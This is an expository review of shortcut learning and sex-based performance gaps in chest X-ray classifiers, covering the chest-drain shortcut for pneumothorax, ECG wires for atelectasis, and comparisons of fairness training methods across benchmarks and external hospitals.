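A chest drain is a tube inserted through the chest wall to let out air or fluid. It is the standard treatment for a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, so many images labeled with that disease show a drain, and a classifier can score well by detecting the tube instead of the disease. In 2024 Olesen and colleagues proposed that this shortcut causes much of the sex gap for pneumothorax, because drains are more common in one sex than the other. This can explain why the gap reverses between the NIH images and CheXpert, which breast tissue could not. But their main test used fewer than 1,000 labeled images, and teams that have since trained models to ignore drains have not reported how this affected the sex gap.

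### Detecting the treatment instead of the disease

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist found the shortcut while reviewing the mistakes of a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH images. Many of the pneumothoraces the model missed had no drain. The radiologist then labeled the drains in the test images. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

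The classifier therefore performed poorly on the patients who most need a diagnosis, despite its overall AUROC of 0.87. A patient with a drain is already being treated, but an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) found the same weakness in models trained on up to 24,000 CheXpert images. They tested each model on 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 with neither pneumothorax nor a drain. With the largest training set, AUROC was 0.85 when every pneumothorax image showed a drain and 0.77 when none did. On NIH images, the same models scored 0.81 and 0.66.

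### A search for badly served patients

Olesen and colleagues used a slice discovery method, which looks for groups of similar patients on whom a classifier does badly, even if nothing in the records identifies the group. They trained a ResNet50 with the same sampling rule and ten random splits as Weng's team, and kept the images with drain labels out of training. The search has four steps:

1. **Features.** They recorded the trained network's features $h$ for each image.
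2. **Reduction.** They inserted a new layer with 128 outputs between the features and the final layer, and trained only that layer to predict the disease. Unlike principal component analysis, this tends to keep information that matters for the prediction.
3. **Clustering.** They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the patients as points from several bell-shaped clouds and estimates the centre and spread of each. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra clouds, determined how many to use. They clustered patients with and without the disease separately.
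4. **Ranking.** They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the label $y_i$:

$$\text{BS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A sick patient with a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one with 0.3 adds 0.49. AUROC could not rank these clusters, because a cluster of sick patients has no healthy ones to compare them with. Small clusters can score badly by chance, so the team resampled each cluster and picked as the worst the one whose score was still high at the low end of its resampled range.

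A person then has to work out what the best and worst clusters have in common. For pneumothorax, the team compared how often drains and other diseases appeared in these clusters. In both collections and both sexes, the model gave higher pneumothorax probabilities to images with drains. Its Brier scores were worst for patients with pneumothorax but no drain and patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, as expected if the model used drains as a shortcut. One sentence in the article reverses the drain rates of the worst clusters, probably by mistake.

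*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects to searching a model's own features in this way. Training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant variation, so the features may no longer contain the cause of a failure. This objection is fair for subtle differences in image quality, but it matters less for drains because a model that relies on drains must represent them in its features.

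### How unequal drain rates produce a sex gap

Most of the drain labels came from people without medical training. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes how two team members studied guides to reading tubes on X-rays and labeled 3,709 NIH pneumothorax images. The team kept the 3,543 images on which both were certain. A drain detector trained on these labels reached an AUROC of 0.90 against a radiologist's labels. Olesen's team had 972 labeled CheXpert images, with and without pneumothorax.

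| Collection and patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

Suppose that a model detects only drains, giving a score of 1 to every image with a drain and 0 to every other image. Let $a$ be the share of patients with pneumothorax who have a drain, and $b$ the share among patients without pneumothorax. A randomly chosen sick patient outranks a healthy one with probability $a(1-b)$ and ties with probability $ab+(1-a)(1-b)$. Ties count half, so

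$$\text{AUROC}=a(1-b)+\tfrac12\left[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\right]=\frac{1+a-b}{2}$$

On CheXpert, this gives 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, a sex gap of −0.04. The model checks for a drain in the same way for everyone and uses no information about sex. It does worse on men because more men than women without a pneumothorax have a drain, for example to remove fluid, and the model wrongly classifies these men as positive.

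In the NIH collection, by contrast, drains are more common among men with pneumothorax than among women with it, so the model detects a larger share of the men's cases. If drains were equally common in men and women without pneumothorax, the gap would be +0.03. The same shortcut could therefore favor men in one collection and women in the other, as Weng's team found.

But the NIH figure depends on the difference in drain rates between men and women without pneumothorax, which nobody had measured because the manual labels cover only images with pneumothorax. If drains were 8.3 percentage points more common in men than in women without pneumothorax, as in CheXpert, the NIH gap would be −0.01 instead.

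Real classifiers also use the lungs, so drains should affect them less. If a model's AUROC is $A_d$ for sick patients with a drain and $A_n$ for those without, each measured against the same healthy patients, its overall AUROC is $aA_d+(1-a)A_n$, where $a$ is the share of sick patients with a drain. Oakden-Rayner's team measured 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. With those values, the 0.067 difference in drain rates between the sexes among sick NIH patients adds only 0.067 × 0.17, or about +0.01, to the sex gap. A much larger gap on those images would need another cause, or a sex difference in drains among healthy patients.

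The drain rates are uncertain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax images in their NIH test set, far above the rates in the table. By the formula above, a rate of 80% would give an overall AUROC of 0.91, but the reported AUROC was 0.87, which fits a rate of about 59%. The counts in Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, give a rate of 63% in the official NIH test set. That set has about nine images per patient, versus three in the rest of the collection, so it may contain more patients with long hospital stays and drains.

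### The test with equal drain rates

To test the explanation, Olesen and colleagues measured AUROC by sex on two versions of a CheXpert test set. One kept the natural drain rates, and the other had the same drain rate for men and women. Across the ten splits, the difference in AUROC between men and women was significant with natural drain rates (Mann–Whitney test, p < 0.001) but not with equal ones (p > 0.1). They concluded that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap.

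A non-significant result does not show that the gap closed. With ten values per sex, the test would miss a gap as large as one standard deviation of those values about half the time. The article shows the AUROCs only in a plot and does not test whether the gap in the second set was smaller than in the first. A modest reduction in the gap can make a significant result non-significant, especially if equalising the drain rates meant discarding images and made the results noisier.

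The significant result also has limits, because only images with drain labels could be used in this comparison. The ten splits changed the training data but drew their test images from the same pool of at most 972. If half of those images were of women and half showed a pneumothorax, the choice of patients would give the AUROC gap a margin of error of about ±0.06. The 8.3-point difference in drain rates among patients without pneumothorax would have a margin of about 7 points, so that difference may be much smaller or larger in CheXpert as a whole.

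Equalising drain rates also changes which patients are compared. Patients with drains may have larger pneumothoraces or be sicker in other ways, so equalising the rates may also make the groups more alike in severity. The best and worst clusters also differed in other diseases, which Olesen and colleagues mention as another possible cause but do not explore further.

Earlier results from Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues fit this explanation less well. In their two test scenarios, either all the pneumothorax images had drains or none did, and the healthy images never had any. Drain rates were therefore the same for both sexes, yet AUROC was generally higher for women. The article shows these differences only in a plot, with no statistical test, so they may be noise. If they are real, unequal drain rates in the test set cannot be the whole cause.

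It is also unclear how general the gap is. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant sex gap in AUROC on CheXpert for pneumothorax or any other finding, though they could have missed a small one.

### ECG wires and atelectasis

Olesen and colleagues repeated the search for atelectasis. This time they noticed that the best and worst clusters seemed to differ in how many images showed ECG wires, the cables that connect a patient to a heart monitor. They labeled 100 random images from each of four clusters:

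| Patients | Images with ECG wires, best cluster | Images with ECG wires, worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| No atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

We would expect this pattern from a model that treats wires as a sign of atelectasis. Such a model does well on sick patients with wires and healthy patients without them.

The link to sex is much weaker for ECG wires than for drains. The article gives no wire rates for men and women and does not repeat the AUROC comparison with equal rates. Without those rates, nobody can calculate which sex the shortcut would favor. The model could also be responding to the way the image was taken rather than to the wires, because monitored patients are often too ill to stand and have their X-rays taken in bed.

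Newer models can use wires as well. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), a general model that accepts images and text had to separate normal from abnormal CheXpert images. "Wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and ECG leads, was among the concepts that most influenced its answers. The experiment did not cover atelectasis or compare the sexes.

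### Drains in current foundation models

Large pretrained models still have this problem. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) compared eight encoders on the SIIM-ACR set, a public collection in which experts outlined each pneumothorax. For the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, which are the hardest to see, sensitivity with the encoders frozen was 0.84 to 0.97 when the image showed a drain and 0.44 to 0.58 when it did not.

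Sensitivity differs greatly between cases with and without drains. Li and colleagues describe the results without drains as no better than random guessing, but sensitivity alone cannot show this, because a model that detects half of all cases and raises few false alarms is far better than chance. Retraining the whole encoder significantly improved sensitivity without drains for only two of the eight models, from 0.50 to 0.72 for MedImageInsight and from 0.48 to 0.59 for Ark+.

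Sourget and colleagues found that five CLIP-based models did better on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not compare the sexes separately for images with drains and images without.

Pedersen and colleagues found a smaller difference for MedCLIP on the NIH images, with an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, and no notable difference between men and women. But their patient counts suggest that they compared sick patients with drains to healthy patients with drains, and sick patients without drains to healthy patients without them. A drain cannot help the model separate the sick from the healthy within either group, so the small difference is weak evidence of how much the model relies on drains. The drain labels for the healthy patients also came from software. When the team examined five images, they found drains in three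 that were labeled as having none.

### Training models to ignore the drain

If drains cause part of the sex gap, making a classifier less dependent on them should reduce that part without using the patient's sex. Two studies from 2026 report large reductions in this dependence.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, treat the shortcut as a calibration problem. Pneumothorax is more common among patients with a drain, so a well-calibrated model must give them higher probabilities even when the lungs provide no evidence either way. Their remedy adjusts the probabilities to what they would be if the disease were equally common with and without a drain. If $\pi_g$ is the disease frequency in drain group $g$ and $\pi^*$ is the common target, the adjusted probability $r'$ satisfies

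$$\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

Suppose that 75% of patients with drains have a pneumothorax, against 25% of those without drains. A sick patient has no drain, but their lungs have an appearance four times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones, so the calibrated probability of pneumothorax is 0.57. A healthy patient has a drain, and their lungs have an appearance half as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. Their probability is 0.60, so the model ranks them above the sick patient. If the prevalence in both groups is set to a common target of 50%, the sick patient's probability becomes 0.80 and the healthy patient's becomes 0.33, which puts them in the right order.

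Kina and Petersen built training sets from CheXpert in which 75% of pneumothorax images had a drain and 75% of the others did not, a stronger link than in the labeled images that Olesen's team used. They then tested an "aligned" comparison, where patients with pneumothorax have drains and those without it do not, so relying on drains as a shortcut helps, and a "misaligned" one, where the pattern is reversed and the shortcut hurts.

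| Model | Aligned AUROC, before | Misaligned AUROC, before | Aligned AUROC, after | Misaligned AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The DenseNet had relied on drains so heavily that it usually ranked healthy patients with a drain above sick patients without one. The recovery to 0.73 shows that its features still contained information about the lungs. The adjustment went too far for the two foundation models. They did better on the misaligned comparison afterwards, which suggests that a drain now slightly lowered their scores for pneumothorax.

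The test set had only 100 images, but its small size can't explain the rise from 0.23 to 0.73. The adjustment requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, which is a practical drawback. Kina and Petersen also tried a training penalty that doesn't need this information for new patients. It discourages different average scores for patients with the same diagnosis but different drain status. The penalty gave the best overall balance for MedImageInsight, at 0.77 and 0.89.

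In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) changed the classifier's training. A clinician told an AI coding agent that drains might be a shortcut, and the agent trained a detector to label which NIH images showed drains. It then balanced the training data across the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain, each present or absent, and used an adversarial method to remove information about drains from the features. The adversarial method follows the same idea as adversarial debiasing for sex, but targets drains instead.

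A measure of the model's dependence on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. AUROC on images without drains rose from 0.87 to 0.96 on the Vietnamese VinDr-CXR collection and from 0.70 to 0.90 on images from a hospital in Nagoya, Japan. It also rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on SIIM-ACR, but this is not an external test because SIIM-ACR, like the RSNA set, consists of relabeled NIH images.

Neither study reports results by sex, so whether these remedies narrow the sex gap is unknown. On CheXpert, the drain-only example suggests that ignoring drains would lower women's AUROC more than men's. That would look like levelling down, but the lost performance would have come from detecting patients who already have a chest drain. A test set of 100 images is far too small to measure a change of a few hundredths in AUROC. Zhao and colleagues tested their model on 181,739 images from CheXpert, which records each patient's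 sex, so splitting those results by sex and drain status would be a much stronger test.

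## Nine fairness training methods compared on one task

Training a model to ignore chest drains only helps if drains cause the gap. Fairness training pushes the results for different groups closer together whatever the cause. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues compared nine such methods on chest X-rays. For the worst-served group, none did significantly better than the simplest, balanced training, which samples each group equally often. Some methods equalised error rates, but only by making the classifier worse for every group. Later benchmarks have mostly had similar results, although a 2026 study more than halved the sex gap in error rates with a small drop in AUROC.

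### Changing how much each patient counts

Standard training weights the average loss on images of women, $\bar L_f$, and on images of men, $\bar L_m$, by each sex's share of the images. Balanced training weights them equally, minimising $\tfrac12\bar L_f+\tfrac12\bar L_m$. On CheXpert, it therefore samples each image of a woman 1.46 times as often as each image of a man. On MIMIC-CXR the ratio is only 1.09, so balancing by sex changes little there.

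Another option is to train a separate model for each sex. Neither sex can then gain at the other's expense, but each model learns from only about half the images, and the hospital must know a patient's sex to choose the model.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) moves weight during training towards the group with the higher loss. After each batch of images, it updates the weight $q_g$ of each group and minimises the weighted loss:

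$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\,e^{\eta L_{g'}}},\qquad L=\sum_g q_g L_g$$

Suppose the loss is 0.60 for women and 0.50 for men, and the step size $\eta$ is 1. If the two groups start with equal weights, the weight for women rises to 0.525 after one batch and to 0.73 after ten.

Two other methods don't use the patient's sex. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a standard model, then trains a second one with extra weight on the images the first model got wrong. Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) weights each image using a second network, which is trained to make the weighted loss as large as possible. Both methods risk concentrating on mislabeled images, since even a good model appears to get those wrong.

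### Making the scores alike

Adversarial debiasing adds a second network, the adversary. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the adversary tries to guess the patient's group from the disease model's score $S$ and the diagnosis $Y$. Let $L_D$ be the disease loss and $L_A$ the adversary's loss. The adversary changes its weights $\phi$ to reduce $L_A$, while the disease model changes its weights $\theta$ to reduce $L_D-\lambda L_A$:

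$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\frac{\partial L_A}{\partial\phi},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_D}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_A}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

A common way to do both at once is to reverse a gradient. Training works backwards from the output to calculate the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Where the gradient passes from the adversary into the disease model, the program multiplies it by $-\lambda$, so the adversary gets better at using a clue while the disease model removes it. For example, if healthy women score lower than healthy men, the adversary learns to guess "woman" for healthy patients with low scores. The reversed gradient then raises healthy women's scores and lowers healthy men's until the guess is no better than chance.

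Giving the adversary the diagnosis matters because otherwise the disease model would have to give men and women the same overall distribution of scores, even if one sex is sick more often. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that the two groups' error rates would then have to add up to at least the difference between their disease rates. On MIMIC-CXR, No Finding applies to 42.6% of women's images and 37.1% of men's, so the error rates would have to add up to at least 5.5%.

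Matching penalties have the same aim but need no adversary. They add a term for the distance $D$ between each group's scores and everyone's scores, calculated separately for patients with and without the disease:

$$L=\bar L+\lambda\sum_{y}\sum_g D\big(P(S\mid Y=y,G=g),\,P(S\mid Y=y)\big)$$

A method called MeanMatch compares only the mean scores. MMDMatch uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions. For two sets of scores $s$ and $t$,

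$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(s,s')+\mathbb E\,k(t,t')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(s,t)$$

where $k$ is large when two scores are close together. If both sets have the same distribution, scores are as close to the other set as to their own, and the result is zero. Suppose that half of the sick men score 0.9 and half 0.3, while every sick woman scores 0.6. MeanMatch detects no difference, although a threshold of 0.7 would catch half of the men and none of the women. MMDMatch would penalise the difference.

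The ninth method, FairALM, treats fairness as a constraint and adjusts the penalty for violating it as training proceeds.

### The 2022 comparison

Zhang and colleagues used all the images in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and trained separate DenseNet-121 classifiers for No Finding, pneumothorax and fracture. They set aside a sixth of each dataset for testing and divided the rest into five folds. For every setting of every method, they trained five models, each using a different fold to decide when to stop. They kept each method's setting with the best average AUROC for the worst-served group. They then calculated bootstrapped 95% intervals for the difference between each method and balanced training.

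No method significantly outperformed balanced training on any measure. JTT and ARL seemed to produce worse models with poorer calibration. Balanced training sometimes did better than standard training or separate models, especially in AUROC. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Chest X-ray Classifiers*, an earlier workshop paper on the benchmark, reported slightly more positive results, with certain methods giving limited improvements for the worst-served group on some measures and attributes.

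The results differ by patient attribute:

- **Sex:** Standard training left significant gaps on No Finding in MIMIC-CXR, and no method significantly improved on balanced training. The article and its appendix show the results for men and women only in plots, so they give no exact values for the gaps.
- **Age:** The gaps were especially large, and every model had a much lower AUROC for older patients.
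- **Ethnicity:** At a fixed threshold, standard training missed more disease in Black patients than in White patients, but their AUROCs did not differ significantly.

The comparison could have missed a small improvement for rare diseases. The MIMIC-CXR test set would contain only about 440 images of women with fractures. At an AUROC of 0.80, the margin of error for women would be about ±0.025, although comparing two models on the same images is more precise.

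Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the fairness penalty by raising $\lambda$, in some cases up to 100, for adversarial debiasing, MMDMatch and MeanMatch. All three methods reached equalized odds, but only at large values of $\lambda$, where AUROC fell sharply and calibration worsened. No value of $\lambda$ improved overall performance for any group, since any gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity. The article plots these results by ethnic group for No Finding on MIMIC-CXR, but not by sex.

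These methods did little to close the gaps in the main comparison because choosing settings by the AUROC of the worst-served group ruled out the strong penalties that equalise error rates.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group, or for everyone. In this invented example, each model examines 100 sick men and 100 sick women, and all four raise the same number of false alarms:

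| Model | Sick men detected | Sick women detected | Sex gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85 | 80 | +0.05 |
| A | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 82 | +0.08 |

Model C detects more disease in both sexes than the standard model, but it ranks last when models are judged only by the sex gap. A and B rank best by that measure, although A detects no more sick women than the standard model and B misses five more.

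*Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026), which compared six strategies on the NIH images, reports an extreme case. The strategy with the smallest median sex gap in AUROC (0.022 in absolute terms) had a median AUROC of 0.486 for the worse-served sex, no better than guessing.

### Why equal error rates can spoil calibration

In an imperfect model, equalized odds across all thresholds conflicts with calibration when a disease is more common in one sex. To see by how much, suppose a matching penalty has worked perfectly, so that sick men and sick women have the same distribution of scores, $f_1$, and healthy men and healthy women share another, $f_0$. If $q_g$ is the disease frequency in sex $g$, Bayes' rule gives the true odds of disease at a score $s$:

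$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid s,g)}{P(Y=0\mid s,g)}=\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}\cdot\frac{q_g}{1-q_g}$$

The first factor is the same for both sexes but the second differs, so the same score corresponds to different risks in men and women.

The label frequencies reported by Zhang and colleagues show how much this matters for sex:

| Collection and label | Frequency, men | Frequency, women | True probability for women at a score that means 50% for men |
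|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, No Finding | 37.1% | 42.6% | 56% |
| MIMIC-CXR, pneumothorax | 4.0% | 2.8% | 41% |
| CheXpert, No Finding | 9.9% | 10.2% | 51% |

The conflict is real for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR but negligible for No Finding on CheXpert. It is probably weaker for sex than the plot for ethnicity suggests. On MIMIC-CXR, No Finding applied to 34.6% of images of White patients and 49.9% of images in the "Other" group, so a score that meant a 50% chance of No Finding for White patients would mean a 65% chance for the "Other" group.

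Parikh and colleagues tested the conflict for sex on CheXpert. They removed half of the positive images of women to make the disease rates of men and women differ more, then used a method that matches the features of men and women with the same diagnosis. The gaps in the table are absolute, so they do not show which sex did worse. The calibration gap is the difference between the sexes in how far the average prediction was from the actual disease frequency.

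| Disease and training | AUROC | Gap in error rates | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, standard | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Edema, matched | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly, standard | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Cardiomegaly, matched | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Matching nearly equalised the error rates and lowered AUROC by only 0.01, but it worsened calibration, as the theory predicts. It can also hide differences in severity. If sick women have milder disease than sick men, a matched model must still give the two groups the same scores. Parikh and colleagues add that the conflict between calibration and equal error rates applies to the scores as a whole, so a calibrated model can sometimes still have equal error rates at one threshold.

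### The worst-served group or equal error rates

Zhang and colleagues argue for judging a model by how well it does for its worst-served group, which is known as minimax fairness. If $\epsilon_g(h)$ is the error of model $h$ in group $g$, the best model is

$$h^*=\arg\min_h\max_g \epsilon_g(h)$$

Since nobody knows the lowest achievable error, in practice one model counts as fairer than another if its worst-served group does better. Under this rule, C is the fairest model in the invented example.

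Zhang and colleagues give two main reasons. A developer can turn a minimax model into one with equal results by making it worse for the better-served groups, but the reverse is much harder. Equalising error rates can also, in effect, change the risk at which doctors treat each group. If a guideline recommends treatment above a certain risk, and the same score means a 50% risk for men but 41% for women, doctors will apply the guideline differently to each sex. They also think that some gaps don't need correcting, because a disease may simply be harder to diagnose in some patients, such as older people with several illnesses.

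The case for equal error rates is based on the decisions a model leads to. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, argue that groups with similar AUROCs can still have seriously unequal error rates at a shared threshold. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, suggest that the right standard depends on how the model is used. They favor the minimax rule for diagnosis, where helping one patient need not harm another, but consider equality between groups important when a model allocates scarce resources such as intensive care beds.

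The choice of metric also affects which sex the minimax rule prioritizes. For No Finding on MIMIC-CXR, Glocker and colleagues found that women had a slightly higher AUROC but also slightly more missed disease. Raising the lowest AUROC would therefore mean improving the model for men, while reducing the highest rate of missed disease would mean improving it for women.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) combines the two aims by looking for models that reduce the gap without increasing any group's error above its level under standard training. A and B would fail this test because each harms at least one sex, and C would fail because it widens the gap.

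### Do other benchmarks agree?

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong and colleagues compared standard training with ten other methods on ten medical image collections, including MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and trained each final model three times. No method was significantly better than standard training, either when tested on images from the same source as the training images or when trained on one of the two chest X-ray collections and tested on the other.

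Unlike Zhang's article, *MEDFAIR* lists results by sex. The table shows a selection for No Finding on MIMIC-CXR:

| Training | AUROC, worse-served sex | AUROC, better-served sex | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8562 | 0.8703 | 0.0141 |
| Balanced | 0.8531 | 0.8684 | 0.0153 |
| Adversarial (LAFTR) | 0.8536 | 0.8696 | 0.0160 |
| GroupDRO | 0.8496 | 0.8657 | 0.0161 |
| EnD | 0.8535 | 0.8654 | 0.0119 |
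| SWAD | 0.8623 | 0.8762 | 0.0139 |

The better-served column is the sum of the other two. Zong and colleagues do not say which sex had worse results, but Glocker's results suggest it was men. EnD, which tries to separate information about sex from information about disease, had the smallest gap of all eleven methods, but its results for both sexes were worse than under standard training. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps and ignores sex, improved results for both and left the gap almost unchanged.

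These differences are small. With about 37,000 test images, the margin of error on each gap is about ±0.008, and repeated images of the same patients make it wider. On CheXpert, the gap under standard training was only 0.0002, so there was hardly anything to fix.

The choice of which trained model to keep mattered more than the choice of method. When Zong and colleagues picked the standard model with the best overall performance, the sex gap on MIMIC-CXR was 0.0237. When they picked the one that did best for the worse-served sex, the gap fell to 0.0141. Most of that drop came from worse performance for the better-served sex, which lost 0.007, while the worse-served sex gained 0.002.

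*MEDFAIR* used a significance test that was too weak to rule out that some methods help. The test compared average ranks over 18 combinations of collection and patient attribute. For the worst-served group, standard training had an average rank of 5.1 out of 11. By the usual formula for this test, another method would have needed an average rank of about 1.6 to be significantly better, which means coming first or second in almost every combination. SWAD's average rank of 2.8 did not meet that threshold, though SWAD may well be a real improvement. The evidence on gaps is clearer, because average ranks for gap size ranged only from 5.2 to 7.5, so no method consistently had the smallest gaps.

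Two benchmarks from 2026 had similar results. The comparison of six strategies on the NIH images found no significant difference in how much AUROC varied between patient groups (p = 0.32). Tan and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven image collections, and most did not reliably beat well-tuned standard training. Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images, often improved both fairness and accuracy. Their collections included skin photographs but no chest X-rays, so this finding may not apply to chest X-ray classifiers.

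Kurian and colleagues report better results. They trained DenseNet-121 models to detect pleural effusion, cardiomegaly and atelectasis in 82,282 MIMIC-CXR images. Their measure of disparity compares the lowest and highest error rates among the groups:

$$1-\frac12\left(\frac{\min_g \text{TPR}_g}{\max_g \text{TPR}_g}+\frac{\min_g \text{FPR}_g}{\max_g \text{FPR}_g}\right)$$

TPR is sensitivity and FPR is the false-positive rate. For example, sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.75 with false-positive rates of 0.20 and 0.17 would give a disparity of about 0.11.

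| Training | Disparity by sex | Change in overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.112 ± 0.011 | none |
| GroupDRO | 0.062 ± 0.006 | −0.008 |
| JTT | 0.055 ± 0.006 | −0.015 |
| Adversarial | 0.044 ± 0.009 | −0.010 |
| Kurian and colleagues' method | 0.054 ± 0.005 | −0.007 |

The paper's own method finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average score and penalises the model when those patients score below healthy ones. It also finds the group whose healthy patients have the highest average score and penalises the model when those patients score above sick ones. Its advantage was larger for age and race than for sex, where adversarial debiasing had the lowest disparity.

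These results contradict Zhang's less directly than they seem to. Kurian and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty to balance equal error rates against AUROC, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose settings by AUROC alone. A moderate penalty may reduce the gap considerably without the heavy losses of closing it completely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also reported more favourable results in 2024, though not consistently at other hospitals.

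However, Kurian and colleagues report neither calibration nor AUROC by sex, so their results do not show whether the smaller gap came with worse performance for men, women or both. The standard errors reflect variation across six training runs but not variation from the choice of test patients. Everyone in the data also had at least one of the three diseases, so they differ from the patients a hospital would normally screen.

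They also did not test the simpler remedy of keeping the standard model and setting a separate threshold for each sex. This leaves the scores unchanged, so AUROC and calibration stay the same. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the thresholds for each group before retraining a model.

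## Fairness training tested at other hospitals

A hospital that buys a classifier usually has different patients from the hospital that supplied the training images. In 2024 Yang and colleagues tested whether fairness training still works in that situation. On images from the original hospital, several methods narrowed the gaps between patient groups with little loss of AUROC, although calibration became less equal. At other hospitals, the models that had been fairest on the original hospital's images were sometimes less fair than other models. Models whose features contained little information about patients' sex, age or race had smaller gaps on average. However, the article gives few figures for sex alone, and in a 2026 experiment, removing most of the information about sex from a model's features had little effect on the sex gap.

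### The 3,456 models

All the chest X-ray models in the main experiment were DenseNet-121 networks trained on MIMIC-CXR. There were 3,456 models, one for each combination of four tasks (No Finding, pleural effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly), four patient attributes (sex, age, race, and sex combined with race), six training methods, twelve random settings per method and three random starting points. Sex alone accounts for 864 of the models.

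The six methods were standard training, balanced training, GroupDRO, weight averaging and two kinds of adversarial debiasing, DANN and CDANN. In DANN, an adversary predicts the patient's group from the disease model's features. In CDANN, the adversary also uses the diagnosis.

Yang and colleagues measured fairness by missed disease, using the false-positive rate for No Finding and the share of sick patients missed for the other three tasks. To assess fairness by sex, they compared 25,782 test images of women with 27,794 of men. For sex and race combined, they compared white men with Black women, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of sex from that of race.

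The external images came from CheXpert, the NIH collection, SIIM-ACR (relabeled NIH images), PadChest and VinDr-CXR. Only CheXpert records race, so every external result involving race depends on it.

### Sex encoding and missed pneumothorax

The team measured sex encoding by freezing each disease model and fitting a logistic regression from its features to the patient's sex.

Models that encoded sex more strongly had larger gaps between men and women in how often they missed pneumothorax. The correlation was R = 0.59 (P = 0.0023), so differences in encoding account for about 35% of the variation in the gap. That P-value implies only about 24 data points, which would give R a 95% interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.80. This correlation is the weakest of the five in the article's text. The others, for age, race, and sex combined with race, range from 0.71 to 0.82.

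The correlation doesn't show that the models use sex to diagnose pneumothorax. The models had different training settings, and a setting could affect both the encoding and the gap. For example, a model trained for longer might learn more anatomy and also miss disease more or less often. Testing whether the encoding causes the gap requires changing the encoding and checking whether the gap changes too.

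Parikh and colleagues did this in 2026 on CheXpert. They made the features of men and women more alike, whatever the diagnosis, and strengthened this matching in steps. The table gives their results for edema (fluid in the lung tissue), averaged over three runs. Both gaps are absolute.

| Matching strength | AUROC for sex, from features | AUROC for sex, from scores within a diagnosis | Gap in error rates | Calibration gap | AUROC for edema |
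|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |

Weak matching removed most of the information about sex from the features but hardly changed the gap. Moderate matching cut the gap by more than three quarters, although the features contained almost as much information about sex as they did under weak matching. The gap tracked how much information about sex the final score contained among patients with the same diagnosis. Results for the features and the gap were similar for cardiomegaly, but the gap tracked the information in the scores less closely.

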